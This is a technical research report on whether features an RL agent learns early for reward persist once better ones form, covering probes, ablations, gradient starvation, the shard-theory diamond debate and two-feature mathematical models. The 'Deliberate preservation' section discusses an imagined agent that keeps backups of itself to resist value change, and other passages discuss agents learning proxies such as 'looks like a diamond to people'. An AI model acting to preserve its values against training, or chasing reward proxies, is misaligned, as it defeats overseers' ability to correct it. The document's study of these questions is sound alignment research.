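# Do features used for reward persist when a model learns better ones?

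## What it means for a feature to persist

Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by making rewarded actions more likely. To earn reward reliably, the network must respond to some property of its input, and the property it responds to can change during training. Suppose developers reward an agent for walking up to diamonds, an example adapted from a thought experiment in AI alignment. At first the agent recognises diamonds by their shine, which is easy to detect and works reliably in a room where the only other objects are bricks and chairs. With more training, the network also comes to represent crystal structure, such as the angles between facets and the way the stone splits light. Crystal structure is a more accurate guide because cut glass shines too. What has happened to the shine feature by then?

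An agent's rewards can't tell us whether it acts on shine or on crystal structure if every shiny object in training is a diamond, because it would go to the same places either way. Its behavior would differ only if there were a shiny object that wasn't a diamond, such as a piece of cut glass.

### How a network holds a feature and acts on it

Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, called its activations. A list of *n* numbers is a point in *n*-dimensional space, and researchers commonly picture a feature as a direction in that space. The further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives the example of word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap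 a little, so deleting one feature usually disturbs some others. Treating features as directions is an approximation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, lists counterexamples in which a concept occupies a curved surface or several interacting subspaces.

In this report, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally and can act on, whether or not it currently does. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses the word in a similarly loose way, for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network. Barez and colleagues use it more strictly, for a structure that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on what the model does with it. Under their definition, a shine direction that no longer influenced anything would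 not be a feature, so the definition would rule out the possibility that a feature persists unused.

Acting on a feature requires a readout, the weights that turn features into an output, an action or an estimate of future reward. In the simplest case the readout is a weighted sum. Let *s* be the strength of shine and *c* the strength of crystal structure, each either 0 or 1, and let the agent's inclination to approach an object be

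score = *a·s* + *b·c*.

If *a* is zero, shine has no influence on the action, however clearly the layer represents it. An agent may have several readouts, and a feature can influence one without influencing another. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained game-playing agents with an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. They found that the two had learned different stand-ins for the goal.

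Policy gradient is a family of training rules that make actions followed by reward more likely by changing the weights that produced them. In the small example, let the probability *p* of approaching rise with the score along the usual logistic curve. After an approach that earns reward *R*, the rule changes the two weights by

Δ*a* = *η R* (1 − *p*) *s* and Δ*b* = *η R* (1 − *p*) *c*,

where *η* is the size of the learning step. Both weights grow whenever both features were active, because the rule assigns credit by activity and has no information about which feature really marks a diamond. The factor (1 − *p*) also shrinks as the agent becomes confident, so a crystal feature that arrives late, when shine already produces the right action, gains weight slowly. And while shine keeps company with reward, nothing in these equations lowers *a*. It falls if an approach to cut glass brings a penalty,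 since *R* is then negative while *c* is zero, or if the developers add weight decay, a steady pull of all weights toward zero. In a full network the same signal also travels back into the earlier layers and alters the weights that compute *s* and *c* in the first place.

Self-supervised learning trains a network without reward, by having it predict parts of its data, such as the next frame of a video or a missing word. This could well produce the crystal feature, since knowing the facets of a stone helps to predict how it will look from another side, but it doesn't directly train the action readout to use that feature. It can, however, change the features the readout already uses. Barez and colleagues report that the directions of features continue to drift after their meaning has settled. If the direction for shine drifted, a readout tuned to the old direction would respond to something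 slightly different, unless training adjusted the two together.

### Four things that can happen to the early feature

Shine may stay in use, with a weight *a* that still affects the score alongside crystal structure or even in place of it. It may stay decodable from the layer even though the agent's actions no longer depend on it. It may become part of the later feature, if the network computes crystal structure partly from patterns of glitter and the readout uses only crystal structure. Or training may erase it, so that the network's internal activity no longer distinguishes shiny objects from dull ones.

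An agent's current behavior is the same whether a feature is unused or erased, but an unused feature is easier to bring back. Changing a single readout weight could make the agent use an unused shine feature again, whereas the network would have to relearn an erased one.

Three tests can tell these outcomes apart. The first uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations, here to say whether an object is shiny. The second is an ablation, which removes a feature from the activations and measures the change in output. The third presents an input on which the two features differ. If the tests worked perfectly, they would give the following results.

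| Fate of shine | Probe for shine | Removing shine | Agent meets cut glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in use | Succeeds | Changes the action | Tends to approach |
| Decodable but unused | Succeeds | Changes nothing | Walks past |
| Part of the crystal feature | Succeeds | Changes the action, by way of the crystal feature | Mostly walks past |
| Erased | Fails | Leaves nothing to measure | Walks past |

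Removing shine changes the action both when the readout uses shine directly and when shine feeds the crystal feature. An experimenter can separate these cases by removing shine while holding the crystal feature at its normal value. If the action then stays the same, shine was affecting it through the crystal feature.

A network can also erase a feature only partly. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on synthetic pictures whose shape, texture and colour varied independently, and asked whether a network suppresses the features its task does not need or merely ignores them. The trained networks partly suppressed them, since probes recovered the unneeded features less well than from an untrained network but still better than chance. These features were never useful during training, so a feature that once earned reward might be affected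 differently.

### What a probe can establish

A successful probe shows that information is available at a layer, but not that training put it there. In Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks, a probe could already recover colour perfectly from one of the upper layers. A probe with enough capacity can even learn arbitrary labels, so researchers compare its accuracy with that of an identical probe trained on random labels. A failed probe does not show that the information is absent, because the network may hold it in a form too complicated for a simple classifier.

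A successful probe also doesn't show that the agent uses the feature. Suppose further training has driven *a* to zero and left *b* at 1, but the layer still carries *s* and a probe labels shiny objects without error. Deleting the shine direction from the activations leaves the score at *c*, so the agent walks to the same stones.

Information can be readable from a network's activations but have little influence on its answers. In vision transformers that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that a probe could accurately read the count from the final layer's activations for the objects, but those activations had no causal influence on the answer. In the middle layers, the objects' activations did influence the answer, although a probe could barely extract the count from them. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues split a working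 truthfulness probe for the language model Gemma-2-9B into components and checked which ones the model's own answers were also sensitive to. Only about 12% of the components that mattered most to the probe were also among those that mattered most to the model. Removing these shared components flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the same number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

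### Why an ablation can mislead

A feature can be in use even if ablating it doesn't change what the agent does. Let *a* and *b* both equal 1, and suppose the agent now approaches anything with a score above 0.5. A diamond scores 2. Without shine it scores 1, so the agent still approaches it, even though shine supplied half the original score. Cut glass scores 1 with shine and 0 without it, so the same ablation stops the agent from approaching it. Whether a feature is in use therefore depends on which inputs we consider, and a change in the score can reveal a contribution that doesn't affect the final action.

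Other parts of the network can also hide a contribution. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disable some components of a language model, others grow in importance and partly make up the loss. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four language models judging factual statements. They found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the model's judgment, and gradually weakened the signal from those neurons. Of 81 later components, 52 opposed the main neurons in the intact model, and their opposition faded in proportion to the signal. On this account, the measured loss is smaller than the main neurons' contribution because removing them also removes the opposition, not because other components switch on to compensate.

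The ablation may also have failed to remove the feature. In an example from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), a network stores the same fact in two coordinates, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe uses the first. Deleting that copy disables the probe, but a new probe can use the second. Behaviour collapses if the readout depended on the first copy and is unchanged if it depended on the second, but the information remains either way. Jiang saw this in networks trained to track how deeply brackets are nested. Deleting the probe's direction reduced task accuracy by close to a third, but a newly trained probe did as well as the old one.

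The remedy is to keep deleting directions until no simple probe beats chance, then compare the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) had earlier combined this kind of thorough removal with a test of behaviour, and found that a model doesn't necessarily use a feature that a probe can detect accurately. When Jiang applied the stricter procedure to two pretrained models, they lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with under 3% for random deletions. Some of their representations had seemed to have no effect when only one direction was deleted. So an ablation that finds shine unused is weak evidence until a new probe has also failed to find shine in what remains.

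### Inputs on which the features disagree

If an agent can go to either cut glass or a dull, uncut diamond, its choice shows whether it follows shine or crystal structure, without anyone having to inspect the network. The best-known test of this kind comes from image recognition. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) combined the shape of one kind of object with the surface texture of another. People chose the shape in 95.9% of their correct decisions, while the network VGG-16 did so in 17.2%. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test on an agent trained by reward. They taught it to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, which suggests that it followed colour more than shape.

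A test that puts two features in conflict shows which one an agent prefers, but the other may still affect its choices. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, an agent choosing between cut glass and a dull diamond prefers the diamond, yet it would approach the glass if that were the only object there. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, also distinguish preference under conflict from reliance on ordinary images. To measure reliance, they weakened shape or texture in photographs and recorded the loss of accuracy. An earlier study of this kind had found that networks depended more on shape. But when the two distortions did comparable damage to the differences between categories, all five of the convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy when texture was weakened. The earlier result was apparently due in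 large part to the strength of the distortion.

### Following a feature from one checkpoint to the next

To test whether a feature persists, researchers must compare a network with earlier versions of itself, usually through checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training. A shine probe trained on an early checkpoint may fail on a later one only because the feature's direction has drifted, and that failure would look like erasure. Researchers can avoid this mistake by training a new probe at each checkpoint, provided they already know which feature to look for.

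A sparse autoencoder requires no such advance knowledge. It learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation from a few of them, so each entry tends to represent one recognisable thing. But separate autoencoders for separate checkpoints produce separate dictionaries, and entry 512 in one may have no counterpart in the other. A crosscoder fits a single dictionary to several checkpoints at once and gives every entry its own direction in each. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) used crosscoders to sort the features of language models into those that emerge, those that last and those that disappear. Barez and colleagues warn that these methods can report a new feature when an old one's direction has only rotated. A shine feature that seems to vanish while an unfamiliar one appears may therefore still be present. They also warn that a feature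 found in only one model may have no effect on its output.

### The kinds of evidence

A direct study would train an agent by reward until ablations showed that it acted on shine, continue until it had learned crystal structure, and apply all three tests throughout. No known study does all of this, and the available evidence is indirect for different reasons. Arguments from how policy gradient assigns credit address reward itself, but they depend on assumptions about how computation is divided within a real network. Mathematical models give exact results, but only for networks far simpler than any agent. Controlled experiments can give a model both an easy feature and a better one, but most train on labelled examples rather than reward. Checkpoints of language models show many features appearing and disappearing, but under self-supervised learning, where no reward selected them. Game-playing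 agents do learn from reward, but behavioural tests alone cannot distinguish an unused feature from an erased one. Language models trained further with reward already have most of their features from pretraining, so the early feature was usually learned for prediction. Animals and people also learn from reward and keep learning for years, but their brains' learning rules may differ from policy gradient in the respects that matter here.

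## The argument that reward protects the first concept

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that a concept tied to reward early in training can keep guiding an agent as it becomes far more capable. A concept here is a feature that stands for a kind of thing in the world, such as a diamond. Turner asked whether simple training methods could produce a machine that makes a lot of diamonds, a goal much easier to specify than human values. The essay tells a story about a future system, and Turner admits he made up many of the details. It reports no experiment.

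In the story, the network first learns a concept of a diamond through self-supervised learning, because the concept helps it predict its data. It then learns to imitate people moving around a simulation, some of whom walk towards diamonds. Next, the developers reward the agent for approaching a diamond and penalise it for approaching other things, including sapphires, chairs and a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. Turner expects policy gradient to tie the action of approaching to the diamond concept, since the network already represents diamonds strongly and few of its other concepts separate the rewarded approaches from the penalised ones. Turner calls the result a shard, a learned part of the network that pushes towards certain actions in certain situations.

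The tasks then get harder. The agent plays chess and solves mazes, and at the end of each task it finds a diamond and receives a reward. Self-supervised learning continues, so the network keeps acquiring more advanced concepts, including some that people might find "alien". On Turner's account, these don't replace the diamond concept in guiding behavior, because the diamond shard already steers the agent to its rewards. Each reward reinforces the diamond concept again, which gives it what Turner calls "job security". The later concepts get little training signal because the diamond concept already produces the right actions, an effect called gradient starvation.

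The early concept in this story is the one the developers want, but the mechanism would also protect an unwanted one. In the earlier example, by this reasoning, reward would protect shine from being replaced by crystal structure. The sapphires and the white object are there to stop the agent from settling on something like shine at the start.

### Lang's two objections

Turner argued that credit assignment retains the diamond concept in the weights because it identifies the diamond-recognising circuit as responsible for reward. Leon Lang, another alignment researcher, doubted this and thought the circuit would remain simply because it is good for making predictions. A network that predicts what it will see has to represent diamonds if there are any around, whether or not it is rewarded for finding them.

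Both explanations could be true of a concept that is still useful for prediction. But once a better concept has made the early one useless for prediction, Lang's reason for expecting it to survive no longer applies, and of the two, only reward could maintain it.

Lang's other objection was that the diamond shard could lose its influence over the agent's actions. Lang wrote the agent's policy as

policy(*o*) = softmax( Σᵢ *aᵢ*(*o*) · *fᵢ*(*o*) ).

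Here *o* is what the agent observes, *fᵢ*(*o*) is the list of scores that shard *i* gives to the possible actions, and *aᵢ*(*o*) is how strongly that shard is active. The softmax function turns the total scores into probabilities. The diamond shard is number 0, and at first *a*₀ is close to 1 in almost every situation.

Suppose the agent has to learn to solve mazes. Training could extend *f*₀ so that the diamond shard handles mazes too, or it could lower *a*₀ in mazes while another shard learns to solve them. Lang thought the second might happen if the diamond shard had become so complicated that building a separate part was simpler than adding more behaviour to it. If this happened in one kind of task after another, the diamond shard could lose all its influence, even if the network represented diamonds as clearly as before.

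Turner didn't find this route plausible but agreed that the diamond shard could lose influence in some ways. The question was how much it would lose. An agent that cares about games as well as diamonds still makes diamonds, and people who take up an enjoyable new activity don't usually lose their other values.

Under Lang's formula, policy gradient raises *a*₀ after a rewarded action if the diamond shard scored that action above its average over the actions the agent might have taken, and lowers *a*₀ if it scored the action below that average. Suppose an agent in a maze can turn left or right, both shards have a strength of 1, and the maze shard scores right 3 points above left. If the diamond shard scores left 1 point above right, the agent turns right 88% of the time, and each reward for turning right weakens the diamond shard. If the diamond shard instead scores right 1 point above left,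 each reward for turning right strengthens both shards, but the maze shard gains three times as much.

So in this model, reward directly weakens the diamond shard only where the shard favours the wrong action. A shard that plans routes to diamonds would seldom do that in Turner's mazes, which all have a diamond at the end. A shard that heads straight for any visible diamond would keep walking into walls, and would lose its influence in those situations. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a related process in language models. Reinforcement learning should amplify the parts of a mixture that earn more reward and suppress those that earn less. If two parts earn the same reward, this kind of selection should favour neither.

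How widely a shard applies also matters. Mallen (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, argues that widely applicable patterns receive more updates in total than narrow ones, and that tendencies that training never exercises may atrophy. Turner's argument relies on the diamond shard being active in nearly every task. But a general habit of planning could be just as broad, and would be useful from the first move of a chess game, before any diamond comes into view.

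### What starvation could block

Turner's argument conflates whether the network keeps the diamond concept with whether that concept continues to control the agent's actions. A concept could survive because it helps prediction and still have no effect on what the agent does. The sentence about starvation in Turner's essay concerns control, and it claims only that the diamond concept keeps the agent from acting *exclusively* on alien concepts. An agent that acted on both diamond and alien concepts would be consistent with that claim.

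Starvation by reward can't stop the later concepts from forming, because the network learns them by prediction, and its prediction errors train it however good the agent already is at reaching diamonds. At most, starvation could block the link from a later concept to action. In the earlier shine-and-crystal example, that link is the weight *b* on crystal structure.

Even there, the two parts of the mechanism conflict. While the agent reliably walks to diamonds, its confidence shrinks the updates to both weights, so shine gains almost nothing either. Reward then mostly leaves the early link unchanged instead of renewing it, and weight decay could slowly weaken the link. A harder task makes the agent unsure again and restores the updates, but to both weights equally. If *a* starts at 2 and *b* at 0, and later training adds 3 to each, crystal structure then supplies three eighths of the score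 for a diamond. The increasingly difficult tasks that keep reinforcing the early concept would therefore also reinforce later ones.

Starvation also offers no protection if self-supervised learning changes the diamond concept itself, which the readout already uses. In Turner's story, this would be harmless as long as the changed concept still identified diamonds.

### When a later concept earns more reward

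Starvation works only if the early concept already earns nearly all the available reward. In a long exchange under Turner's essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that it wouldn't, because people make systematic mistakes when giving rewards. They might, for example, reward the agent for approaching a convincing fake. A concept such as "looks like a diamond to people" would match the rewards in those cases, where the true diamond concept would not. Wentworth expected the weight on the better-matching concept to grow exponentially with its advantage in predicting rewards.

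Turner replied that the effect would be closer to proportional to the error rate. He argued that an agent that sometimes earned reward for a fake would come to value both real diamonds and things that look like them. Many later rewards, such as those for collecting diamonds in a text game, would hardly involve the concept of looking like a diamond. Quintin Pope, another participant, expected many shards with slightly different interpretations of a diamond, so that the agent might prefer polished stones to rough ones. Wentworth objected that a mixture of shards needn't produce mixed behaviour, since a closely correlated group with enough weight would control the agent.

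Replacement should be easiest in this case, because the later concept is a better guide to reward than the early one. Turner accepts that the later concept gains some influence and disputes only how much. The disagreement is about how fast influence grows, which an experiment could measure.

### Soares on general ability and reflection

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that diamonds would remain central in an agent capable enough to matter. He argued that training focused only on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards them, while training that required thought would reward other internal goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. He also expected the agent to learn many goals that were close to valuing diamonds but not the same, including an attraction to glittering things or to stones cut in a certain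 style.

Soares's last objection was that when an agent reflects on its motives and tries to resolve the conflicts between them, the strongest motive needn't win. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faint unease about it, yet decide on reflection that the unease was right. An agent's desire for diamonds could lose out in the same way, even if it had dominated the agent's behaviour until then.

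Turner answered that the chess games and mazes already demanded thought, and that it would be fine for the agent to value other things as well. The near misses were a serious worry, but Turner saw no reason why they would arise in place of a diamond goal rather than alongside it. Turner argued that an agent that chooses plans by how many diamonds they yield would, when reflecting, reject a plan to adopt goals that yield fewer. Turner conceded that a motive could still be lost if it conflicted directly with other powerful ones, and that it would have to be active across many situations, including reflection, to last.

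Turner's reply about reflection works only if the diamond shard controls the agent's decisions when reflection begins, and Soares's point about general ability is a reason to doubt that it would. Every hard task rewards planning and understanding, which an agent would also use to examine itself. Another participant in the discussion similarly argued that the shards most closely tied to planning would have the most influence on what the agent became. Years of reward for finding diamonds in mazes might do little to make diamonds matter when the agent thinks about its own goals.

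### Deliberate preservation

The claim that a reflective agent would protect its diamond concept is separate from the claim about credit assignment. Credit assignment acts on any network trained by reward, even one that represents nothing about its own training, whereas deliberate preservation requires an agent that understands how training changes it and can interfere. For instance, Turner imagines such an agent keeping backups of itself and restoring one if its values shift.

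Deliberate preservation by such an agent could explain why a concept lasts once the agent can protect it, but not how the concept survived until then. A commenter on the essay suggested that deliberate preservation might be all that stops the drift towards stranger and more effective concepts. If so, the early concept could be gone before the agent could protect it. Experiments on small agents can test the claim about credit, but they provide almost no evidence about preservation by a capable agent.

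To preserve its goal, an agent also has to work out what the goal means after its model of the world changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers agents whose goals are defined in terms of an outdated model. In the main example, an agent's goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which has four positions in its old model and five in its new one. De Blanc's method translates each new position into probabilities over the old positions, choosing the translation that makes the two models behave as similarly as possible. It then applies the old goal to the translated position, so the agent still aims for the right-hand end. In a network, the equivalent would be to feed the new concepts into the old one and leave the readout unchanged. But someone has to build de Blanc's translation in explicitly, and policy gradient has no such step.

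### How much depends on early training

Turner's argument requires the effects of early training to last until an agent can protect its own concepts. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of how its training unfolded. At one extreme, training never deletes the circuits that a network learns early, and the final model still uses them for the parts of the task they first solved. At the other, training often replaces clumsy early circuits with more powerful ones. Hebbar and Hubinger mostly took no position on which extreme is closer to the truth.

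A commenter on Turner's essay leaned towards the second view for very large networks. Each training step strengthens every input that would have contributed to the right result, so it isn't clear why training should develop the successful shard and not the others. The weights of a very large network also change so little that the order of its experiences might hardly matter, although such networks usually train on more data, which could make the order matter again.

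The comments on Hebbar and Hubinger's essay include a small demonstration of the opposite. Someone trained a two-layer network for about 100 steps with a penalty on large weights, then removed the penalty. The network's boundary between its two classes differed from that of a network trained without the penalty, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 more steps. A sceptic replied that this showed only that a deliberate intervention can change the course of training, and that ordinary runs could still all reach the same solution. That may be enough for Turner's argument, because the early diamond training is a deliberate intervention.

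Another commenter there expected reinforcement learning to be especially path dependent because an agent's behaviour determines what it learns from next. An agent that ignores dull stones never learns that some are diamonds, so it never earns the rewards that would reinforce using crystal structure when shine is absent. This also protects the early feature, but through a different mechanism from starvation, and developers could remove the protection by making the agent explore.

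*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found experimentally that training an agent too heavily on its first experiences can ruin its later learning, even when the data it collects later are good enough to learn from. Researchers at first suspected that such networks were reusing poor features from early in training, which would be close to Turner's mechanism. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that more recent work favours other explanations, such as neurons that have stopped responding and weights that have grown too large. An agent might therefore keep using an early feature because it has become bad at learning anything new, not because that feature keeps getting credit for the reward.

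Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to testing Turner's prediction. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained 96 of them again, in most cases with a different object. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have, and reversing the order of the stages could change their final preferences considerably. Brown and Young consider this consistent with gradient starvation. However, the new feature was only a different colour or shape, no more accurate or economical than the old one.

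What a network learns first does not always persist. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), small networks learned a rule of conduct from people and then entered a stage that rewarded only completing the task. The probability that they would break the rule passed 99% within five exposures to each situation. Networks that kept training on their stored earlier experience almost always followed the rule. In Turner's story, by contrast, a diamond accompanies every reward, so later training never rewards the agent for abandoning the early concept. If the early concept does last in such a setting, the reinforcement it keeps receiving may matter more than its having been learned first.

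## Mathematical models of two competing features

Turner's argument relies on gradient starvation, and Turner and Wentworth disagreed about how fast a better-matching concept would gain influence. Both the starvation and the speed can be calculated exactly in a model with only two features and two weights. The results depend heavily on the training rule, and policy gradient can starve a later feature far more severely than the rules most of the theory covers.

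### What gradient starvation means

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They considered a class with two features that never occur outside it, one present in every example of the class and the other in only some. Once the common feature gives the right answer, the network learns little about the rarer one. Suppose the rarer feature appears in a tenth of the class's examples and training stops when the network is 99.99% confident on the common feature alone. By their bound, the network is then at most 72% confident on an example with only the rarer feature, even though that feature perfectly predicts the class.

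Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned this into a formal condition. Let *sᵢ* be the strength of feature *i*, meaning how large it is in the network's internal signals, and let *zⱼ*\* be the trained network's response to feature *j*. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if

d*zⱼ*\* / d(*sᵢ*²) < 0,

so that strengthening *i* leaves the network relying less on *j* at the end of training. They proved that a stronger feature starves a weaker one under several assumptions. The network is so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights, which means its features hardly change. It sorts examples into two classes, with weight decay, and the two features overlap slightly in the examples they help with.

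This condition compares the ends of different training runs. It doesn't specify which feature came first, or what happens to a feature the network already uses when it learns a better one. The mathematical model must include a sequence of events to represent either.

### An early feature that is right nine times in ten

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) analyses a network in which one part has learned an easy feature and another is learning a better one. Its loss fits the example of shine and crystal structure. Crystal structure is +1 for a diamond and −1 for glass. Shine is +1 for a shiny object and −1 for a dull one, and it matches crystal structure nine times in ten. The exceptions are dull diamonds and shiny pieces of glass.

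Let *c* now be the weight on crystal structure and *s* the weight on shine. The score in favour of the right answer is *c* + *s* for an ordinary stone and *c* − *s* for an exception. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for labelled examples, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Its average here is

*L* = −0.9 ln φ(*c* + *s*) − 0.1 ln φ(*c* − *s*),

where φ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a score into a probability.

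Before the network has a feature for crystal structure, *c* is 0 and training raises *s* until φ(*s*) = 0.9, at *s* = ln 9 ≈ 2.20. The model's confidence in shine then matches how often shine is right. The weight stops rising there because the rare large errors on exceptions balance the frequent small errors on ordinary stones.

Now crystal structure becomes available. Without the shine feature, training would initially raise *c* at a rate of 0.5. With *s* at 2.20, the initial rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, or 36% as much. Qiu and colleagues give the general factor as 4λ(1 − λ), where λ is how often the early feature is right. An early feature that is right 99% of the time would cut the rate to 4% of what it would be without that feature, and one that is right 99.9% of the time would cut it to 0.4%.

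Starvation therefore delays the better feature but doesn't stop it. As *c* grows, the value of *s* that minimises the loss falls:

| Weight *c* on crystal structure | Best weight *s* on shine | Shine's share of an ordinary stone's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.57 | 61% |
| 2 | 1.28 | 39% |
| 5 | 1.11 | 18% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 10% |

The best value of *s* never falls below (ln 9)/2 = 1.10. This figure comes from differentiating the loss and doesn't appear in *Complexity Matters*, which describes *s* as tending to 0 as *c* grows without limit. When *c* is very large, the loss is tiny at any moderate *s*, so the minimum is extremely shallow, but it stays near *s* = 1.10 while shine's share of the score tends to zero.

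*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studied the same pair of features under a closely related loss. In its equations, too, the early feature's weight stops changing only when it reaches half the logarithm of the odds that the feature is right, which is 1.10 here.

In terms of the fates described earlier, shine stays in use, but barely. Once *c* exceeds *s*, deleting shine changes no decision about any stone in training. Shine would still matter for a stone whose facets the model couldn't see. With crystal structure contributing nothing, a shiny stone would score 1.10, and the model would call it a diamond with a probability of 75%.

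### How slowly shine loses its share

The loss also determines how long the change takes. Training time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Starting from *s* = 2.20 and *c* = 0, the model begins to classify the exceptions correctly at time 15, when both weights are about 1.8. At time 100, *c* is 4.0 and *s* is 1.25. At time 1,000, *c* is 6.4 and *s* is 1.12, so ten times as much training reduces shine's share only from 24% to 15%.

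The slowdown follows from a general result proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017). Under this kind of loss, a linear classifier approaches the max-margin solution, which keeps the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest examples, but it does so only logarithmically in training time. In the two-feature example, the max-margin solution ignores shine however often shine agrees with the right answer, provided there are some exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues found that in practice the early feature's share seemed to level off at a value that depended on how often it agreed with the right answer. Training picks up the correlation in its first steps, when the errors are large, and then has only small errors left to undo it.

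This calculation bears on the dispute between Turner and Wentworth. When exceptions are rare, the initial pull on the better feature is about four times the rate of exceptions, which resembles Turner's guess that influence would grow roughly in proportion to the rate of mistaken rewards. In the long run, however, the better feature supplies nearly the whole score no matter how rare the exceptions are, which is closer to Wentworth's view.

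The example also assumes that crystal structure is equally easy to read on every stone. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that without this assumption, even the max-margin solution can keep the early feature permanently. In real image data, a classifier needs larger weights to fit many examples than to fit a few. It can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the early feature for the ordinary cases and the better one mainly for the exceptions, even though the better feature alone could give every answer. If fitting the exceptions alone takes 1% of the weight needed to fit everything, their simplified bound puts the early feature's weight at 0.8 or more, on a scale where the classifier's smallest margin is 1.

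### Squared error has a finite target

Reinforcement learning often trains the critic's estimates of future reward by squared error. In the example, suppose the target is +1 for a diamond and −1 for glass. The average loss, up to a constant factor, is

0.9 (*c* + *s* − 1)² + 0.1 (*c* − *s* − 1)².

With squared error, *s* settles at 0.8 while shine is the only feature. When crystal structure arrives, its initial pull is again 36% of what it would have been without shine. After that, the two losses affect *s* differently. Under squared error, the best *s* for a given *c* is 0.8(1 − *c*), which is exactly 0 when *c* reaches 1. *s* also falls fairly fast. At time 20, it is about 0.02 under squared error but still 1.68 under cross-entropy.

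The difference arises because squared error has a finite target. When the target is 1, a score of 1.2 is penalized, so any remaining shine weight adds error by making ordinary stones score too high or exceptions too low. Under cross-entropy, a higher score for the right answer always lowers the loss slightly. Shine still raises that score for nine stones in ten, and when *c* is large, it adds very little loss on the tenth.

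Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, found the same result in a squared-error model with many early features. These features are accidental patterns that help fit the training examples but carry no information about new ones. The network fits them quickly and learns the one reliable feature slowly. As the reliable feature's coefficient θ rises towards 1, the weights on the accidental patterns shrink in proportion to 1 − θ.

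So an agent's critic readout, trained by squared error, would drop the early feature, shine, while its actor readout might keep using it. That would be consistent with Langosco and colleagues' finding that an agent's actor and critic had learned different stand-ins for the goal, although their experiment didn't test this explanation.

### Policy gradient keeps strengthening the early feature

Now let the model be an agent that chooses between two actions, approaching a stone and walking past. It earns a reward of 1 for approaching a diamond or passing glass, and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is

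*J* = 0.9 φ(*c* + *s*) + 0.1 φ(*c* − *s*),

and policy gradient changes the weights in the direction that raises *J* fastest. While shine is alone, *s* grows at the rate 0.8 φ(*s*)(1 − φ(*s*)), which is always positive. The agent earns most by following shine every time, so there is no value at which *s* settles. It keeps growing, though more and more slowly.

The pull on crystal structure when it arrives is φ(*s*)(1 − φ(*s*)), which is largest at *s* = 0. It is 36% of that maximum at *s* = 2.20, as before, 7% at *s* = 4, and about 1% at *s* = 6. Under cross-entropy, *s* has stopped at 2.20, so a later arrival does not weaken the pull on the better feature any further. Under policy gradient, the pull is weaker the later the better feature arrives.

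At *s* = 6 the agent earns only about 90% of the available reward, because it gets almost every exception wrong. A confident agent is therefore enough to cause starvation under policy gradient, even when the early feature earns well short of the full reward. The agent picks the right action for an exception about once in 400 tries, and exceptions are a tenth of the stones, so it sees a successful exception about once in 4,000 stones. Punishing the wrong choice doesn't help much, because confidence also shrinks the update after a mistake.

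Starting from *s* = 6, policy gradient takes about 2,080 units of training time to get the exceptions right, compared with 66 starting from *s* = 2.20. The weight on shine begins to fall once *c* passes about 1.10, is down to 4.2 when the agent starts handling exceptions correctly, and eventually approaches 1.10, as it does under cross-entropy. The two rules make almost the same updates when the agent is nearly always right. Policy gradient changes the length of the delay, which could easily exceed the time available in a real training run.

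### Ray interference

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, had analysed this slowdown in a more general form. Their simplest agent faces two kinds of situation, each with its own right action. If *u* is the probability that the agent acts rightly in a situation, the speed at which it improves there contains the factor

*u*(1 − *u*) under on-policy reward, and 1 − *u* under supervised learning.

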